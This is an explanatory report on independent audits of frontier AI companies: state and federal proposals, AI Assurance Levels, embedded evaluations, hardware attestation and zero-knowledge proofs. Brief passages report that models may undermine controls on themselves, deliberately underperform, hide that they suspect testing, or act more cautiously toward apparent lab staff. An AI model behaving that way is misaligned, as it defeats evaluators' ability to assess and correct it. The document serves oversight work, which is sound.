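Other critics doubt that better rules for auditors would be enough. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. Audits could still be useful even if Pascal is right, because courts and regulators need evidence about what a company did, but an audit that goes only to the company's board would help them very little.

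The six companies have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They know their own systems, and common standards would at least make their audits easier to compare. But they would be writing the criteria for their own assessment. If the administration wanted to prevent this without a new law, it could ask the companies to adopt standards written by someone else and to publish their auditors' names, terms and conclusions.

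### Proposals in Congress

Federal legislation could replace these pledges with duties. Two proposals are the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI backs, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft. The draft's table of contents lists a section on CAISI, the government's testing centre, followed by provisions on transparency, "independent verification" and whistleblower protection. CAISI would be an obvious candidate to supervise the verifiers, since it has run dozens of its own evaluations and has expertise that an Illinois emergency agency lacks. But it is also exposed to political pressure, as the reported order to pause its public assessments showed.

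OpenAI's support for a federal bill is not a reason to dismiss it. A company may prefer one national rule to several state ones, or want its competitors to bear the same costs. For any such bill, it matters how it distributes three powers:

- The power to choose an auditor protects against leniency. A developer that holds it can avoid a strict firm.
- The power to license auditors protects against incompetence, provided that the licensing body tests applicants and does not just collect their names.
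- The power to supervise them protects against careless work after they have the licence. The supervisor needs access to the auditors' evidence and the authority to punish.

Illinois and the White House accord both give the first power to the developer and the other two to nobody. A federal law could improve on both and still leave developers some choice of auditor. For example, a public body could draw up a shortlist of three licensed firms for each company.

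CDT, which has listed eight factors that third-party assessment needs to work, says that even excellent auditors would face difficulties, because it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings and there is little agreement about which risks matter most. Illinois deals with the disagreement by defining catastrophic risk narrowly, which gives its auditors a manageable task but excludes harms that build up slowly. If a chatbot seriously harmed thousands of people one at a time, no single incident would reach the threshold of more than 50 victims, and an auditor could still report that the developer had complied with the Act.

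These proposals all face political obstacles. Duball reports that President Trump still opposes federal AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete.

The Illinois law will let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the Illinois agency has designated it as equivalent. The conditions include requiring independent third-party audits that are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter, and requiring developers to report serious incidents to a government. The accord would be unlikely to qualify, since its four layers do not include such reporting. A federal law with weak audits would not qualify either, so developers would still need the yearly audit that Illinois requires unless Congress overrode the state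 laws, as some members have tried to do.

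## AI Assurance Levels and hardware-backed proof of what was tested

An accounting firm that reads a developer's documents for two weeks and a technical team that spends a year inside the company could both call their work an audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits, partly by how much the auditor had to take on trust.

### The four levels

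| Level | Scope | Access and duration | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One AI system and the company's decisions about it | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents; usually a few weeks | Most of what the company says | In three weeks of testing, we found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
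| 2: moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | A partial view of the models' internal workings, records of decisions, interviews with staff; months | The parts we sampled are typical, and the company is not deceiving us | We repeated the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure |
| 3: high | Potentially everything the company does | A full view of the models and the right to examine anything; several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | We can see every major training run, and there are no hidden ones above the agreed size |
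| 4: very high | Everything, including the hardware | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several separate audit teams; continuous | Well-studied cryptography is sound, and nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

For the invented test Y, a level 1 auditor could ask the model new questions about laboratory work, but would take the company's word that the public gets the same version. A level 2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's runs, ask staff how they chose the 70% threshold, and check that the tested model matches the released one. A level 3 auditor could watch the tests as they happened. A level 4 auditor would allow for the possibility that the company had falsified its logs.

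Audits at Levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and sloppy work, but probably not fraud. Level 4 is for cases where each side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company, so a level 3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Kim and colleagues use a scale that combines evidence and safety. Their lowest rating means the assessors did not get enough access, and the next means the system falls short of basic industry practice. A system's overall rating is that of its worst stage, so a company that blocks access to one stage gets the lowest rating. With AALs, the same company might get a level 1 report that sounds reassuring. Brundage and colleagues do want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when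 a company refuses access without good reason, but readers would have to find those conclusions in the report because the level would not show them.

Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the most advanced practice at the time, and counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among its first examples. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and thought level 2 would be achievable by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but with significant investment, level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027.

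### Pilots since January 2026

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in the same month, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported. The non-profit promotes outside audits of frontier developers. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor.

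According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, whose money METR refuses, and AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard. These ties matter less for a think tank than they would for an auditor, but AVERI wants to influence what people expect of an audit, and AIUC would benefit from more demand for audits.

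Other organisations have tested deeper access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts METR's short, narrow engagements inside Anthropic and OpenAI as the first two "embedded" assessments of a frontier developer.

A longer pilot began in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless it confirms the fact independently or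 OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may tell readers so.

The pilot's length and access resemble those of a level 2 audit, but it covers only one kind of risk, whereas a level 2 audit would also examine the company's wider practices. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months, which would bring the duration closer to level 3. They would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the models' alignment.

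### What a test of one model can miss

The internal research model behind most of OpenAI's July attack was not a public product, so even a flawless audit of the company's public models would have missed it. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. It can arise in several ways:

- The auditor tests the best-known model, while staff use a riskier one internally.
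- The auditor tests the right model, but the company later loosens a filter or gives the model new tools.
- Each safeguard works well alone, but they fail together.
- The public service is secure, but thieves can copy the model from a poorly protected training server and run it without any safeguards.

Good safeguards can fail together. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a separate filter catches 90% of them. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of the requests get through (0.1 × 0.1). If both miss the same requests, 10% get through. An auditor who tests the model and the filter separately can't tell which is the case.

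Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead auditor to look at three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the way the company makes decisions. Hardware records can limit the size of any model the company might be hiding. Suppose a company can't account for 2,000 of its chips, each capable of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. In 90 days, those chips could perform

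2,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

or about 60% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Such a limit becomes less reassuring as developers learn to build better models with the same computing power.

Information about how a company makes decisions helps an auditor judge how far to trust its documents. For example, it can show who wrote a risk report and whether that person was under pressure to approve a release. An auditor needs both tests of models and audits of systems and governance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that the tests give the most direct insight into dangerous capabilities, while the audits give broader and more durable coverage.

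*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says level 2 and above have the broadest scope in the existing literature. It adds that nobody had proposed auditing whether a company's staff understand their own systems, which they find harder as AI does more of the research. It also notes that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, does not require access to the development process, the code or the staff. An evaluator could therefore meet AEF-1 and still fall short of level 2.

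### When a finding should lapse

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when circumstances change, so auditors have to state the conditions on which each finding depends. For example, a finding might hold only while the company offers the version of the model that the auditor tested, keeps its biology filter on and does not connect the model to laboratory software. If one of these conditions changed, the finding would be suspended or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it.

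Some parts of an audit would need to be renewed more often than others. An auditor might examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review its decisions after each major release or serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the model for changes in its behaviour or settings.

Strict conditions would make findings lapse very quickly. Suppose a finding depends on five conditions, each with a 5% chance of changing in any week. The chance that all five still hold after four weeks is

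0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

and after 13 weeks it is only 4%. If every change required a new audit, auditors would never finish. If the company decided which changes mattered, it could keep a favourable finding alive for too long. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review. A reasonable compromise would be to have the auditor fix the triggers in advance and, after a change, repeat only the tests it could affect.

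### An attested test, step by step

An expiry condition is useful only if someone can tell when the model has changed. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) notes that outsiders currently can't confirm that the system an inspector examined is the one in use, or that the inspector's transcript is complete. Hardware attestation, a signed statement from a chip about which software and data it ran, could provide part of the missing evidence.

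The method uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from files. Changing any part of a file produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A developer can therefore publish a model's hash without revealing the model.

The test runs in a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The steps below follow a design by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, except that the first is an addition, to stop a developer from choosing among several models after seeing their scores:

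1. The developer commits to one model by publishing its hash.
2. The evaluator prepares hidden questions and the software that marks the answers, and agrees on both with a regulator.
3. The processor starts its protected area and signs a statement of the software it has loaded there. The developer and the evaluator check this statement before they send anything.
4. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with the test. Only the protected area can decrypt them, so neither side sees the other's secrets.
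5. The processor calculates the hashes of the model and the test, runs the test and releases only the overall score.
6. The chip signs a statement linking the two hashes to the score, and the processor publishes it in a public log.

If the hardware is sound, the signed statement proves that this model produced this score on this test, so the developer could not have substituted a safer model or changed the result.

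But the statement does not show that the test was any good. The chip would have signed the misleading score from the cybersecurity benchmark whose harness cut a model off at its first line break. The fault would also have been harder to find, because only the overall score leaves the protected area, so nobody could have read the unfinished answers. The developer and the evaluator could agree to release some answers, but these might reveal secrets about the test or the model.

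The statement also doesn't show that customers get the model that was tested. A company that only had its test attested could still serve a different one. The design by Schnabl and colleagues includes a further check, in which the company also runs its public service in protected processors. These confirm that the model's hash matches the one in the log, and sign each reply.

A hash also doesn't show whether a change is important. Altering one of a model's billions of numbers changes the hash even if the model behaves exactly as before. A new hash is therefore a good reason to review a finding, but isn't enough on its own to declare it invalid.

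### A prototype with a small model

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). To fit it into the protected area, they compressed the model to four bits per parameter. They ran three benchmarks with 500 prompts each and compared the protected processor with an ordinary one and with a graphics chip (GPU), which ran the model uncompressed:

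| | Protected processor | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but this figure is for an ordinary processor without the protection. With protection, the test cost about 48 times as much as on a GPU.

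The delay is a bigger problem than the price. If a model wrote 1,000 tokens for each of test Y's 100 questions, the protected processor would need about 15 hours and the GPU about eight minutes. The attested test would still cost less than $6. An agent that produced three million tokens would take 19 days on the protected processor.

The compressed model also scored 7.5 points lower than the full one on MMLU, although differences in context size may explain part of the gap. The chip can attest that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the two are equally capable. In a test for dangerous skills, a similar drop could put the compressed model below a threshold that the full model would exceed.

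GPUs with built-in protection would avoid much of this. Schnabl and colleagues expect them to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. In 2025, however, this protection worked only within a single GPU, so a model had to fit on one. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of protected Nvidia chips by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AISI, but it too used only small models that were not in commercial use.

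Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, because a flawed chip or a dishonest manufacturer could make a false statement look genuine. In the prototype the maker was Amazon, which also develops AI models. If Amazon used this system to attest to a test of its own model, the signature would be a first-party claim. Running the same test on several manufacturers' chips would make the result harder to fake, but it would also create more places where the model or the questions could leak.

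### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the developer commits to a model, runs it on a question, and supplies a proof with the answer. Anyone can then check that the committed model produced the answer, without seeing its weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

With this method, unlike with a protected processor, the developer normally sees the questions in a hidden test because it runs the model itself. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, can hide a question from the person checking the proof, but it is not designed to hide it from the company running the model. The developer has already committed to a model, so it can't adapt that model to the test, but it could train its next one on the questions.

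The proofs also require a lot of computation. One pass through GPT-2, a language model from 2019, involves more than 100 million multiplications, and some other steps are hard to express in the form the proofs require. *NanoZK* measured its proofs only on much smaller components and projected its performance for GPT-2. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that another system, zkGPT, produced a proof for a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. The Llama model in the attested test has about 68 times as many parameters.

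Researchers are now aiming at larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, which proves a calculation in small pieces and merges the proofs into one whose size does not depend on the model's size. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. Its intended uses include showing customers that an intermediary has not switched them to a cheaper model, and helping to verify that developers keep to limits on the pace of AI development. Outsiders could rely on such proofs even though a developer helped design the system, if independent experts had examined the method and the proof-checking software.

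Neither method can reveal a model that the developer never submitted. Brundage and colleagues propose looking for hidden models in other ways, such as accounting for computing power and rewarding whistleblowers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research group FAR.AI, summarizes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. It lists further options, including repeating a company's calculations and using analogue sensors.

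### Cost and access

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000–600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, $5 million is 0.05% of revenue, so cost is a weak objection for the largest developers but a more serious one for start-ups. Brundage and colleagues reply that the audit level should match the risk, and that automation may lower the price, though auditors may need to spend the savings on more thorough tests.

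Developers may worry more about exposing their secrets than about the audit fee. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied whether auditors could make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to a model's internal workings for estimating whether the model treated two groups differently, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response. Seeing just one layer of a language model's internal calculations provided most of the benefit of access for detecting its lies.

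The first two tasks used small models trained for the experiment, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. But they suggest that a single level can be misleading, because on some questions a level 1 auditor allowed many queries might do as well as a level 2 auditor allowed only a few.

### Too few auditors

Apollo's pilot takes six people four months, or two person-years, to examine one kind of risk at one company. Ten such investigations a year at each of the six companies in the White House accord would take 120 person-years. That is a lot for a field of a few hundred full-time evaluators, many of whom already have other work.

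Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Krywko quotes him in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American. Brundage and colleagues propose having a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations, and giving academics extra training so that they can take part.

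These measures would help, but they take time. Auditors might also turn down the most dangerous systems for fear of a lawsuit that could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, while making sure somebody remains liable if a system causes harm.

### Methods that lag behind the models

Krywko reports that there is no standard for a rigorous AI audit and that models are changing faster than the methods for testing them. In August, the non-profit lab Transluce found that models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An evaluator working inside a company on an employee's account might therefore see better behaviour than the public does.

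Brundage and colleagues propose keeping an audit's goals fixed while letting auditors change their methods as models change. Level 2 auditors would also look for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming. This is sensible, but it does not give them a reliable way to detect a model that hides its suspicion that it is being tested. More access only improves their chances of noticing.

Longer access can also make auditors less independent. Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and join the staff for drinks will find it harder to criticise people who have become their friends. This risk could grow at higher levels, since a level 3 audit lasts for years. Brundage and colleagues would require stricter independence at these levels, including payment from a source other than the company at level 3 and several independently selected teams at level 4.

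### A number that looks official

A numbered scale could make a weak audit look more authoritative than it is. A customer who sees "AAL-1" in an advertisement may think the product has passed an official safety test, when the auditor may have relied mostly on what the company said. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not count an AAL-1 assessment as an audit. They also note that the public has long expected financial audits to rule out fraud, although auditors promise much less.

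One proposal is for each report to state its level, scope, exclusions and reasoning in a standard form. This would help careful readers, but companies tend to leave such details out of their announcements, as they do when announcing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The level would be harder to misread if the main assumption appeared next to it, as in "AAL-1: relies on the company's statements".

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want would also define the levels more precisely. Without such a body, an auditor can claim a higher level than its audit supports and risk little more than criticism.
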